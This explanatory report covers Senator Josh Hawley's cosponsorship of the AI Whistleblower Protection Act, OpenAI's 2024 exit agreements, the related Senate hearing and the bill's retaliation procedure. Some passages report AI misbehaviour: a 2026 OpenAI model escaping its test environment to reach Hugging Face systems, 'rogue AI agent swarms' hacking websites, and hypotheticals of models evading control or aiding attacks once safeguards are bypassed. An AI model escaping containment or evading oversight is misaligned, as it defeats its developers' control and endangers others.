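# Josh Hawley's cosponsorship of the 2025 AI Whistleblower Protection Act

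## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 Senate hearing

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was one of five senators who cosponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) when Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced it on 15 May 2025. The bill would bar employers from punishing workers who report dangers from artificial intelligence, or AI-related lawbreaking, to the government or inside the company. The other four cosponsors were Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, so the bill began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, including Grassley (U.S. Congress, *S. 1792*, 2025). It was still a proposal in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged lawmakers to widen it.

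### Why existing law left AI workers exposed

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Congress has written protections one industry or subject at a time. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, illustrates how specific they are. The Federal Railroad Safety Act covers railway employees who report breaches of rail safety law, and the Food Safety Modernization Act similarly protects workers who pack, process and transport food. A private-sector worker whose complaint fits none of these statutes has, by default, no federal protection against being fired, demoted, threatened or otherwise punished for reporting it.

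No whistleblower law is specific to technology workers. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, suggests that they may be able to use the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which deals with workplace hazards, or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, but neither law has much to do with dangerous AI models.

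The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has a standard that would fit better. It protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. But the act covers only government employees, as Sayidali and colleagues point out.

State law matters because most of the leading AI developers are headquartered in California. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code is fairly strong. It forbids retaliation against workers who report a violation of any local, state or federal law, either to a government agency or within the company. It does not protect a worker who reports a danger that breaks no law. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its tests show that, with a little effort to bypass the safeguards, the model would be extremely useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. An employee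 who warned the government could not rely on the California statute unless the release violated some law or regulation.

A few states go further. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception, while LawAI cites Illinois, where a good-faith belief in a substantial and specific danger is enough for protection. California has since passed SB 53, a frontier AI law with whistleblower protections, but these cover safety disclosures only where the risk is of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

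In 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical employee who foresaw this and told a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have given that employee any protection.

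Contracts and trade secret law further limit what workers can safely disclose. Technology companies commonly require staff to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to reveal company information. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but workers cannot be sure of that in advance, and the uncertainty deters disclosure. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity also does not cover an AI worker who fears a disaster but cannot point to a violation.

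### The exit agreements and what followed

Most of this was little known until May 2024, when the news site Vox reported on the papers that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave to departing employees. The report's central passage, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, described an agreement with non-disclosure and non-disparagement provisions that barred former employees from criticizing the company for life. Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to LawAI, the ban covered even criticism based entirely on public facts.

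Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later, refused to sign the exit agreement. He had about $2 million in equity at stake, according to a profile in TIME. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but confidentiality agreements still prevented him from saying everything he knew.

OpenAI backed down within days. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Gizmodo reported that Vox then obtained leaked documents, signed by Altman and other senior executives, that tied former employees' equity to the restrictions. His signature is hard to reconcile with his account, though it does not prove that he had read the clause. On 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. That covered people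 in Kokotajlo's position. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from future exit papers and released most former staff from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the company was sorry for the distress.

This solved the immediate problem for OpenAI's former staff but did not change the law. Other companies could still write the same contract, and OpenAI had changed only its own policy.

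On 4 June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter argued that without effective government oversight, insiders were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the companies themselves. It said ordinary whistleblower protections did not help because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

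The signatories addressed their demands to the companies and not to Congress. They asked AI developers to commit to four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through a person's vested equity
- an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert body
- a culture of open criticism, with proper protection for trade secrets
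- no retaliation against people who make risk-related confidential information public after other processes have failed

The fourth went furthest. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, but insisted that staff be free to go public until then.

Separately, one or more anonymous whistleblowers used existing law to file a complaint against OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices financial markets. On 1 July their lawyers wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, asking for an investigation. SEC rules forbid companies to impede people from reporting securities violations to the agency. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI's agreements did so by including non-disparagement clauses with no exemption for reports to the SEC, requiring staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to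 federal authorities, and making them waive the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers. The existing law was awkward for people whose underlying worry was AI safety, because they had to present their case as one about securities regulation.

Whistleblowers gave Grassley's office a copy of the letter to Gensler, and his office shared it with the Associated Press. ABC News carried the AP's report as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. In a statement, Grassley said that OpenAI's policies appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers and that its NDAs had to change.

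Grassley (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, sent his own letter to Altman on 1 August. He cited the complaint, the open letter and two *Washington Post* articles, one of which reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date in May. His staff had already asked the company for records twice in July. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and whether he could see the new versions; how many requests it had received from employees since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed the disclosures; and how many SEC investigations it had faced in that time. He set a deadline of 15 August. The second question addresses the complaint's central concern, since a worker who must ask the employer's permission before approaching a regulator has to reveal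 to the employer that he plans to do so.

### The hearing of 17 September 2024

Hawley became involved six weeks later, at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was the subcommittee's chair, and Hawley was its ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party. The two had already drafted a joint framework for AI legislation. Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, described the hearing as the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress. Altman had testified at the first, in May 2023. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, had testified in July 2023, though not as a critic of OpenAI. He appeared as chief executive of Anthropic, a rival he had co-founded.

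The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses for the hearing, which was titled "Insiders' Perspectives". William Saunders, the only one who had been on OpenAI's staff, worked there for three years on alignment, the research that aims to keep AI systems under human control, and resigned in February 2024. He had signed the June letter and attached it to his testimony. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023. Margaret Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, had been a researcher at Google. David Evan Harris had worked at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023.

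Saunders made the most specific accusations. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told the senators that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He said that the company had pioneered some tests for dangerous capabilities but had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. Under questioning, he explained that this happened because OpenAI would tell customers a product would ship by a certain date and only then settle how much safety work to do, subject to office politics. He also said that the company was reluctant to adopt security measures that might slow its researchers down.

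These claims are one man's recollections, offered without documents, though his account of the testing matches what other employees had told the *Washington Post*. The security claim is especially relevant to the later bill, which would protect people who report lapses that could let advanced AI technology be stolen.

Hawley spoke briefly at the start. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), the full record published the next day, he recalled the many executives who had sat in the same seats and made "rosy predictions" about AI. He said they always seemed to have a very significant financial interest in what they were saying. The new witnesses, he said, had been inside the companies and had less of a stake in cheerleading, so the hearing would "start to test those promises". He thanked them for being willing to speak up and said he hoped their evidence would help the senators write laws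 that protected the public.

Hawley directed all his questions to Toner, and most of them concerned Altman. He first asked her to elaborate on her earlier statement that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She agreed to do so as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed, and gave the example of an internal board that was supposed to approve releases of OpenAI technology through Microsoft. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without that approval.

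Hawley then read out Altman's statement to the subcommittee that before any release OpenAI tested its systems extensively, brought in outside experts and put safety monitoring in place, and he asked Toner whether it was accurate. "I believe it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way," she answered, but she added that the real questions were how much was enough and who decided. She said a safety team might help shape a product from the outset, or it might get the finished product a couple of weeks before launch. Hawley then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner said that depended on the speed of its research, and that she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive forecasts were right.

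For a year and a half, witnesses had been telling the subcommittee that America must not lose the AI race to China and that Congress should therefore do little or nothing. He finished by asking Toner why she disagreed. She said the competition was real but that people used it as an "all-purpose excuse to not regulate". China regulated its own AI sector quite heavily, she said, and was struggling with a weak economy and American limits on its access to chips. She added that light regulation could help American companies by making consumers more willing to trust their products.

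Three of the four witnesses asked for better whistleblower protection when Blumenthal raised the subject in his second round of questions. Saunders described the exit agreement he was given when he resigned. He wanted a government contact point staffed by people who understood the technology and could act on a report, and legal protection that did not depend on a suspected violation of law. Mitchell said she had to work out for herself when speaking up would break an NDA. She suggested an agency that workers could call with a hypothetical case, and mandatory whistleblowing briefings for new staff. At the time, a worker faced a rich company's lawyers alone and might lose the salary she needed to pay for her own lawyer.

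Toner said the legal gap was so wide in this industry because technology was so lightly regulated that many worrying practices were lawful. Employees, she said, had to guess whether a concern was enough of a financial matter for the SEC's rules to apply. Blumenthal agreed that a failure to build safety features might be unethical and harmful but still fall outside a strict reading of whistleblower law.

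Hawley said nothing about whistleblower protection at the hearing. In Hendrix's transcript, he last speaks when he calls on Senator Alex Padilla while standing in for Blumenthal during a vote, before Blumenthal's exchange on the subject. He also didn't follow up on Toner's remark about her confidentiality obligations, which would have been a natural opening. Klobuchar and Blackburn, the two other members who spoke that day and later became original cosponsors, did not raise whistleblower protection either. Klobuchar asked about journalism and election deepfakes, and Blackburn asked about privacy and autonomous AI agents.

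## What the bill protects and how a retaliation claim would work

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is short, and its wording closely follows the whistleblower section of the *Anti-Money Laundering Act* of 2020. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the branch of the Labor Department that investigates retaliation complaints, has published rules for the older law. Those rules, *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025), give a good idea of how the shared wording would work for AI.

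### Who could report, what and to whom

The bill would protect "covered individuals", meaning employees and independent contractors, both current and former. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work. Gantt, a Harvard law student, points out in a comparison with California law that the bill is therefore not confined to AI developers. A hospital that fired a nurse for reporting a dangerous diagnostic system could also be liable. The definition of AI is broad too, but it excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation.

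The bill covers reports of an "AI violation", which it defines as either a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI endangers national security or the public's health or safety, provided that the danger is "substantial and specific". The second part of the definition doesn't require a breach of any law, so it fills the gap that the signatories of the 2024 open letter complained about.

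An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. Emerging technology has to match or exceed the state of the art at the time of the lapse. The weak security around GPT-4 that Saunders described would have qualified when GPT-4 was among the best models, but a similar lapse today that exposed only GPT-4 would not.

The bill protects reports of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation or an AI security vulnerability, even if the worker is mistaken. OSHA applies a two-part test to such language: the worker must actually hold the belief, and a reasonable person with the same training and experience could have held it in the same circumstances.

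Outside the company, a worker could report to the Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Unlike the Anti-Money Laundering Act, S. 1792 does not specify that the agency must be federal, so a report to a state agency appears to qualify. Inside the company, the worker could report to a supervisor, or to a colleague who the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate the problem or act on it. The bill does not require workers to report internally first. It also protects people who testify in or assist an official investigation.

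The Anti-Money Laundering Act expressly covers reports that a worker makes as part of the job. S. 1792 has no such phrase, though its reference to "any lawful act" is probably broad enough to cover those reports. The wording matters for safety testers, whose job is to report dangers to their managers.

The list of recipients does not include journalists, campaign groups or the general public. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, a LawAI article, Bullock and Arnold (2025) consider this limit sensible because a broader law might let disgruntled staff pass technical secrets to competitors. They also expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

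Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in their analysis *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want an exception that protects public disclosure when official or internal reports have brought no adequate action, when those channels would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They wrote for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They admit that such an exception would be unprecedented in the United States. Without it, the bill does not meet the open letter's most far-reaching demand.

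The word "lawful" could also limit the bill's protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity only to people who report a suspected violation of law, and S. 1792 does not amend it. An employer could argue that an engineer who revealed trade secrets to warn of a legal danger acted unlawfully and so lost the bill's protection. A court might well reject that argument because it would defeat much of the purpose of the danger clause, but the text does not rule it out.

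### The danger threshold in California's SB 53

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, also protects some reports of dangers that break no law, but only where the danger results from a "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), as the law is formally known, sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the harm must also come from a single incident and arise in one of three ways:

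- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- the model evades the control of its developer or user

S. 1792 contains no casualty or damage figure and no list of causes. It also does not define "substantial and specific", but Gitau and colleagues note that the phrase has three decades of case law under the federal Whistleblower Protection Act.

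| | S. 1792 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Employees and contractors of any employer, current or former | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Size of the danger | "Substantial and specific" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
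| Breaches of law that a worker can report | Federal law connected with AI | SB 53 itself, and through the general labor code any local, state or federal law |
| Contracts | Cannot waive the worker's rights | Developers may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a protected report |

Bullock and Arnold describe a case that falls between the two thresholds. A company's internal tests show that its new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks if a user makes a little effort to bypass its safeguards. The attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds flimsy safeguards and releases the model. An employee who warned the government would have a good claim under S. 1792. SB 53's catastrophic-risk provision would probably not help, because the damage is well under $1 billion and a human would be directing the attack. Gantt's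 example is a model that induces emotional attachment in its users and contributes to psychotic episodes. He considers that a danger to public health under the federal bill but probably not a catastrophic risk under California's law.

SB 53 is stronger in other respects. It requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks and to send monthly updates to the worker who made the report. S. 1792 does not require companies to set up any channel. SB 53's rule on contracts, found in the labor code text on the legal database CounselStack, also goes further than the federal bill's.

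### From complaint to court

S. 1792 would bar an employer from firing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting, harassing or otherwise discriminating against a covered individual because of a protected report. The ban would continue after the job ends. A worker would first file a retaliation complaint with the Secretary of Labor, in practice OSHA. The complaint would follow the procedure in section 42121(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, which Congress wrote for aviation workers in the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century.

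That procedure gives workers 90 days from the retaliation to file. S. 1792 does not state this deadline, but it applies the section's "rules and procedures" with exceptions only for notices and relief. OSHA interprets nearly identical language in the Anti-Money Laundering Act as applying the 90-day limit, so the same deadline would almost certainly apply to AI workers.

Some summaries of the bill omit the shorter deadline for the first complaint. The National Whistleblower Center's advocacy page, *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, gives the time limit for a claim as "a minimum of three years". Gitau and colleagues likewise list only the longer limits, which apply to court actions. A worker who relied on either could miss the first deadline and lose the claim. Proskauer's *Third Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Untimely SOX Whistleblower Claims* describes a late claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley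 Act, which has a 180-day deadline for the first complaint. The plaintiff waited more than two years to go to OSHA, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claim.

The 90 days start when the worker learns, or reasonably should have learned, of the employer's decision. OSHA may excuse a late complaint in a few situations, such as when the worker filed with the wrong agency within the 90 days. OSHA accepts informal complaints, including spoken ones, in any language.

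The worker must then show that the report was a "contributing factor" in what the employer did, meaning any factor that, alone or with others, tends to affect the outcome in any way. At the start, it may be enough that the punishment came soon after the report. The worker does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate, as the Supreme Court ruled on similar language in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). To defeat the claim, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report. This is a much heavier burden than the worker's, which is to show that the report more likely than not contributed.

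On paper, OSHA has 60 days to investigate. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the worker's claim, it issues a preliminary order for relief. Either side then has 30 days to object and ask for a new hearing before an administrative law judge. An objection suspends any payment, but not the worker's reinstatement. The Secretary's final order is due within 120 days of the end of the hearing, and the losing side then has 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals. If the complaint was frivolous or made in bad faith, the worker may have to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

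Gitau and colleagues ask Congress to add injunctive relief so that workers can keep their jobs during litigation. The procedure the bill borrows already provides much of this protection through preliminary reinstatement, which OSHA describes as its normal practice when it finds a violation. Its weakness is that courts have disagreed about whether a judge can enforce a preliminary order against an employer who ignores it.

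If the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker can start again in federal district court. Either party can demand a jury trial. Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act, the department takes the position that workers lose this option once it issues a final decision, even a late one.

The bill bars a worker from suing more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after she knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. She cannot sue after 10 years under any circumstances. On a strict reading, the claim ends when either the six-year or the three-year limit runs out, so someone who knew immediately why she had lost her job would have three years. Gitau and colleagues read the clause as giving the worker the later of the two limits, which would be six years in her case. Berger Montague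 (2018), a law firm, similarly reads the same wording in the Dodd-Frank Act as allowing a suit within either period.

The 10-year cap supports the generous reading, because it would have no effect if six years were always the outer limit. Under the generous reading, a contractor who discovered in the eighth year that a former client had blacklisted him would have until the eleventh year to sue if there were no cap. With the cap, he would have until the tenth.

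A successful worker would get:

- reinstatement with the same seniority
- twice the back pay owed, with interest
- compensatory damages, including legal costs, expert witness fees and reasonable attorneys' fees
- any other appropriate remedy

The National Whistleblower Center notes that the bill does not provide punitive damages, but argues that doubling back pay serves a similar purpose and spares workers the very heavy burden of proof that punitive damages require. The bill does not offer cash awards like those the SEC pays to whistleblowers.

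No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive these rights. An employer could not enforce a clause requiring a worker to go through arbitration or mediation before filing a complaint or lawsuit.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer at an AI company earns a salary of $300,000 a year. She finds a flaw that could let a model escape its test environment. Her manager postpones the fix until after the launch, so she reports the flaw to a federal regulator, and three weeks later the company fires her.

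Her report probably does not concern an AI security vulnerability, because that term covers people acquiring the technology, not a model escaping on its own. She would rely on the danger clause, which would require her to reasonably believe that the flaw posed a substantial and specific danger and that the delay was an inappropriate response.

She complains to OSHA 60 days after losing her job, within the 90-day limit. The company blames her performance. The three-week gap supports her claim that the report was a contributing factor, so the company now needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her regardless. Poor reviews would help the company only if they began before her report. If she still has no final decision 240 days after her dismissal, she can go to court.

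Suppose a whistleblower wins her retaliation claim after 18 months without work. Her lost salary is $450,000, which doubles to $900,000 before interest. She would also recover her lawyers' fees and any damages for emotional distress. If she had earned $200,000 elsewhere during those months, that amount would be subtracted before doubling under OSHA's approach, leaving $250,000 in back pay, or $500,000 once doubled.

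If she also lost shares that would have vested at $300,000 a year, and a court counted them as back pay, the total would rise from $900,000 to $1.8 million. It is uncertain whether a court would count them.

### The drafting criticisms of 2026

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass the bill and say it meets most of the standards for a good whistleblower law, but they also propose a dozen amendments. The first would delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains, and protect reports of the danger itself. They argue that the phrase would require a worker to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

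The reasonable-belief standard resolves part of this. The engineer in the example does not have to prove that her company's response was inadequate, only that she had good reason to think so. But the phrase is still a problem for the first person to notice a danger. If she reports it before anyone has had a chance to respond, she has no grounds yet to believe that anyone failed to. Deleting the phrase would solve this and still leave the demanding requirement of a "substantial and specific" danger.

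Another criticism is that the only legal violations the bill covers are federal ones, while the states have written most of the new AI rules. A researcher who reported a breach of SB 53 would have no claim under the federal bill unless the facts also involved a federal violation, a danger or a security lapse. This gap matters less for employees in California, because state law already protects them when they report breaches of SB 53, and S. 1792 contains nothing that overrides state law. LawAI notes that California's protections do not extend to contractors, whom AI companies often use to test their models.

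Outside evaluators have a more serious problem. AI companies let independent organisations test models before release, often through unpaid partnerships. An evaluator's employee may discover that the AI company has reported its test results selectively, but that company is not her employer. As worded, S. 1792 would stop her own organisation from firing her for going to a regulator, but it would not clearly stop the AI company from cutting off her access or ending the partnership. It also would not protect her if she took her concern straight to the AI company, because the bill covers internal reports only when they go to people at her own employer. Unpaid academics would have even less protection because they have no employer as the bill defines the term. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

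Sayidali and colleagues also want the bill to mention equity. According to self-reported figures they cite, the median total pay of engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. They think the current wording probably lets workers recover vested equity, but courts have often treated the value of unvested equity as speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a California appeals court held that stock options were not wages. OSHA's practice gives workers some support because it counts bonuses, commissions and employers' contributions to profit-sharing plans as part of back pay, though it does not list shares. Congress could remove the doubt with a short addition, and they suggest a sentence that would expressly make equity clawbacks a form of retaliation.

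Even that sentence might not have helped Kokotajlo, because S. 1792 forbids retaliation only for making a report or taking part in an investigation, and OpenAI put his equity at risk because he would not sign an exit agreement.

This is why the criticism about NDAs is the most important. Bullock and Arnold welcome the no-waiver clause as a clear federal statement that companies cannot use contracts to take away workers' right to report. But under S. 1792, a company could still ask every employee to sign a sweeping NDA, and the clause only helps people who know about it and are willing to test it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office finding that sweeping NDAs deter reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

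The critics draw on SEC Rule 21F-17, which was the basis for the 2024 complaint against OpenAI. A company can break the rule by trying to stop a report, even if the attempt fails. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues propose similar wording for AI that would forbid employers to impose or even maintain an agreement that workers could reasonably understand as a ban on protected reports.

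Such a ban would also need someone to enforce it. The SEC can act against a contract without waiting for a victim, whereas S. 1792 relies on workers to bring complaints after they suffer retaliation. Gitau and colleagues separately propose letting the Secretary of Labor fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. This would fill part of the gap, but the fines as drafted apply to retaliation, so Congress would have to extend them to the contracts.

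## Hawley, the other cosponsors and the bill's path in Congress

A senator who cosponsors a bill publicly declares support for it but takes on no obligation. The senator can later vote against it, never mention it again, or withdraw as a cosponsor with the Senate's consent. No number of cosponsors forces the Senate to hold a hearing or a vote. An original cosponsor has usually seen the text before introduction, which suggests some early interest but doesn't show that the senator helped write it.

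S. 1792 has had six cosponsors. Five signed on the first day, and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, joined five months later.

| Cosponsor | Party and state | Joined | Questioned witnesses at the 2024 hearing | Sits on the committee that holds the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Coons | Democrat, Delaware | 15 May 2025 | No | No |
| Marsha Blackburn | Republican, Tennessee | 15 May 2025 | Yes | No |
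| Amy Klobuchar | Democrat, Minnesota | 15 May 2025 | Yes | No |
| Josh Hawley | Republican, Missouri | 15 May 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Brian Schatz | Democrat, Hawaii | 15 May 2025 | No | No |
| Elissa Slotkin | Democrat, Michigan | 8 October 2025 | Not yet a senator | No |

According to U.S. Congress records from October 2026, no cosponsors had joined since Slotkin. Richard Blumenthal is not on the list, even though he, not Hawley, raised whistleblower protection at the 2024 hearing. This may simply be because sponsors often try to start with equal numbers from each party. But his absence is a reason not to treat the list as a measure of who cares most about the issue.

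Two California representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, introduced the House companion, H.R. 3460. They had led the House's bipartisan task force on AI in 2024.

### What Hawley has said and done about the bill

Hawley appears to have made no public statement about S. 1792. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the announcement from Senator Chris Coons's office, quotes Coons, Grassley and several advocates. It lists Hawley as a cosponsor but does not quote him. Blackburn, Klobuchar and Schatz are not quoted either, so his absence is normal for someone who is not leading a bill.

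Coons and Grassley gave different reasons for supporting the bill. Coons said he had long worried that technology companies knew far more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public did. His office presented the bill as a companion to his Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would open up technology companies' data.

Grassley is interested in whistleblowers generally and has worked on their behalf for decades. In *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview* (2025), a set of excerpts published by his office, he said that AI workers had told him things weren't right. He called the government a legitimate "referee within the free enterprise system". He also said the legislation "isn't about upending any non-disclosure agreements" or ending companies' right to confidentiality. The main criticism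 of the bill is that companies could still ask staff to sign sweeping NDAs. Grassley seems to have left that power alone on purpose, perhaps to keep the support of Republicans who dislike new rules for business. Critics who want a ban on such agreements are therefore asking him to change the bill's policy as well as its wording.

The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), probably because it is an employment law that the Labor Department would administer. Hawley is the only HELP member among the seven senators who have sponsored or cosponsored the bill, so he could help it in a way that the other cosponsors cannot. Tracking data from U.S. Congress, dated June 2026, also show that one of the committee's 23 members, a Republican, had cosponsored it. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, where Hawley, Coons, Blackburn and Klobuchar also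 sit, but that committee does not have the bill.

Hawley cannot schedule a hearing or vote on the bill himself. Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, chairs the committee and decides which bills get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, Senator Chuck Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups asking Cassidy to support the bill. A committee member can make the same request with more force, persuade colleagues to sign on, or offer the text as an amendment when the committee marks up another labour bill.

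There is no public sign that Hawley has done any of these things, though he may have lobbied the chairman in private, as senators often do. If so, it had no visible effect. By June 2026, none of his HELP colleagues had joined him, the committee had taken no action, and no senator had debated the bill on the floor.

### His record on technology insiders

On 9 April 2025, five weeks before Grassley introduced the bill, Hawley chaired a hearing of the Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism with one witness, the whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams. She was a former director of global public policy at Facebook, now called Meta. In March, Meta had persuaded an arbitrator to order her to stop promoting her memoir about the company, citing a non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. She told the senators that Meta had worked with the Chinese government on censorship tools and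 had misled Congress about its dealings in China, which Meta denied. Hawley said that the company was threatening her with damages of $50,000 for each public mention of Facebook, even if what she said was true.

This was the same kind of contract that had caused the scandal at OpenAI a year earlier, and Hawley criticized it directly. The hearing is the best evidence that his cosponsorship of S. 1792 reflects a real interest in the problem.

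However, the bill would have done little for Wynn-Williams, because it protects reports about AI and most of her allegations concerned censorship and China. It also covers testimony to Congress but not disclosures in a book.

Like Hawley, Blackburn has done more for named whistleblowers from Meta than she has visibly done for the AI bill. She took over the subcommittee that had held the 2024 hearing, and in September 2025 she used it to hear two former Meta researchers, who alleged that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children.

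### Hawley's own AI bills

Most of Hawley's work on AI has been with Blumenthal, and it puts duties on companies instead of giving rights to their staff. Their 2023 framework proposed requiring developers of powerful models to get a licence from an independent oversight body and letting people sue AI companies for harm. In July 2025 they introduced a bill to stop companies from training AI on copyrighted works or personal data without permission. Hawley's office describes the bill as a continuation of their work on the framework in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*. Hawley also leads the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. In *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, his office mentions a press conference he held to draw attention to children's experiences with chatbots.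 The public record shows no such event for S. 1792.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the closest of these bills to the concerns of AI whistleblowers. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test the most advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of human control. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request before they could deploy a system. A company that broke the rules would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not appear to protect whistleblowers.

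S. 1792 would supply some protection, because it covers reports of AI-related breaches of federal law. If both bills passed, an engineer who told the Energy Department that her employer had withheld test results would be reporting a breach of S. 2938, and S. 1792 would forbid the company from punishing her for the report. She wouldn't need to show a "substantial and specific danger". If only S. 2938 passed, the programme would depend heavily on what companies chose to reveal, and a worker who knew they were hiding something would have about as little protection as she has now. Hawley has backed both bills but has not publicly made this connection.

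He had a good opportunity to do so in September 2026, when several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products could threaten human existence. About a week later, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on S. 2938 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In their letter, they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites and systems, and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

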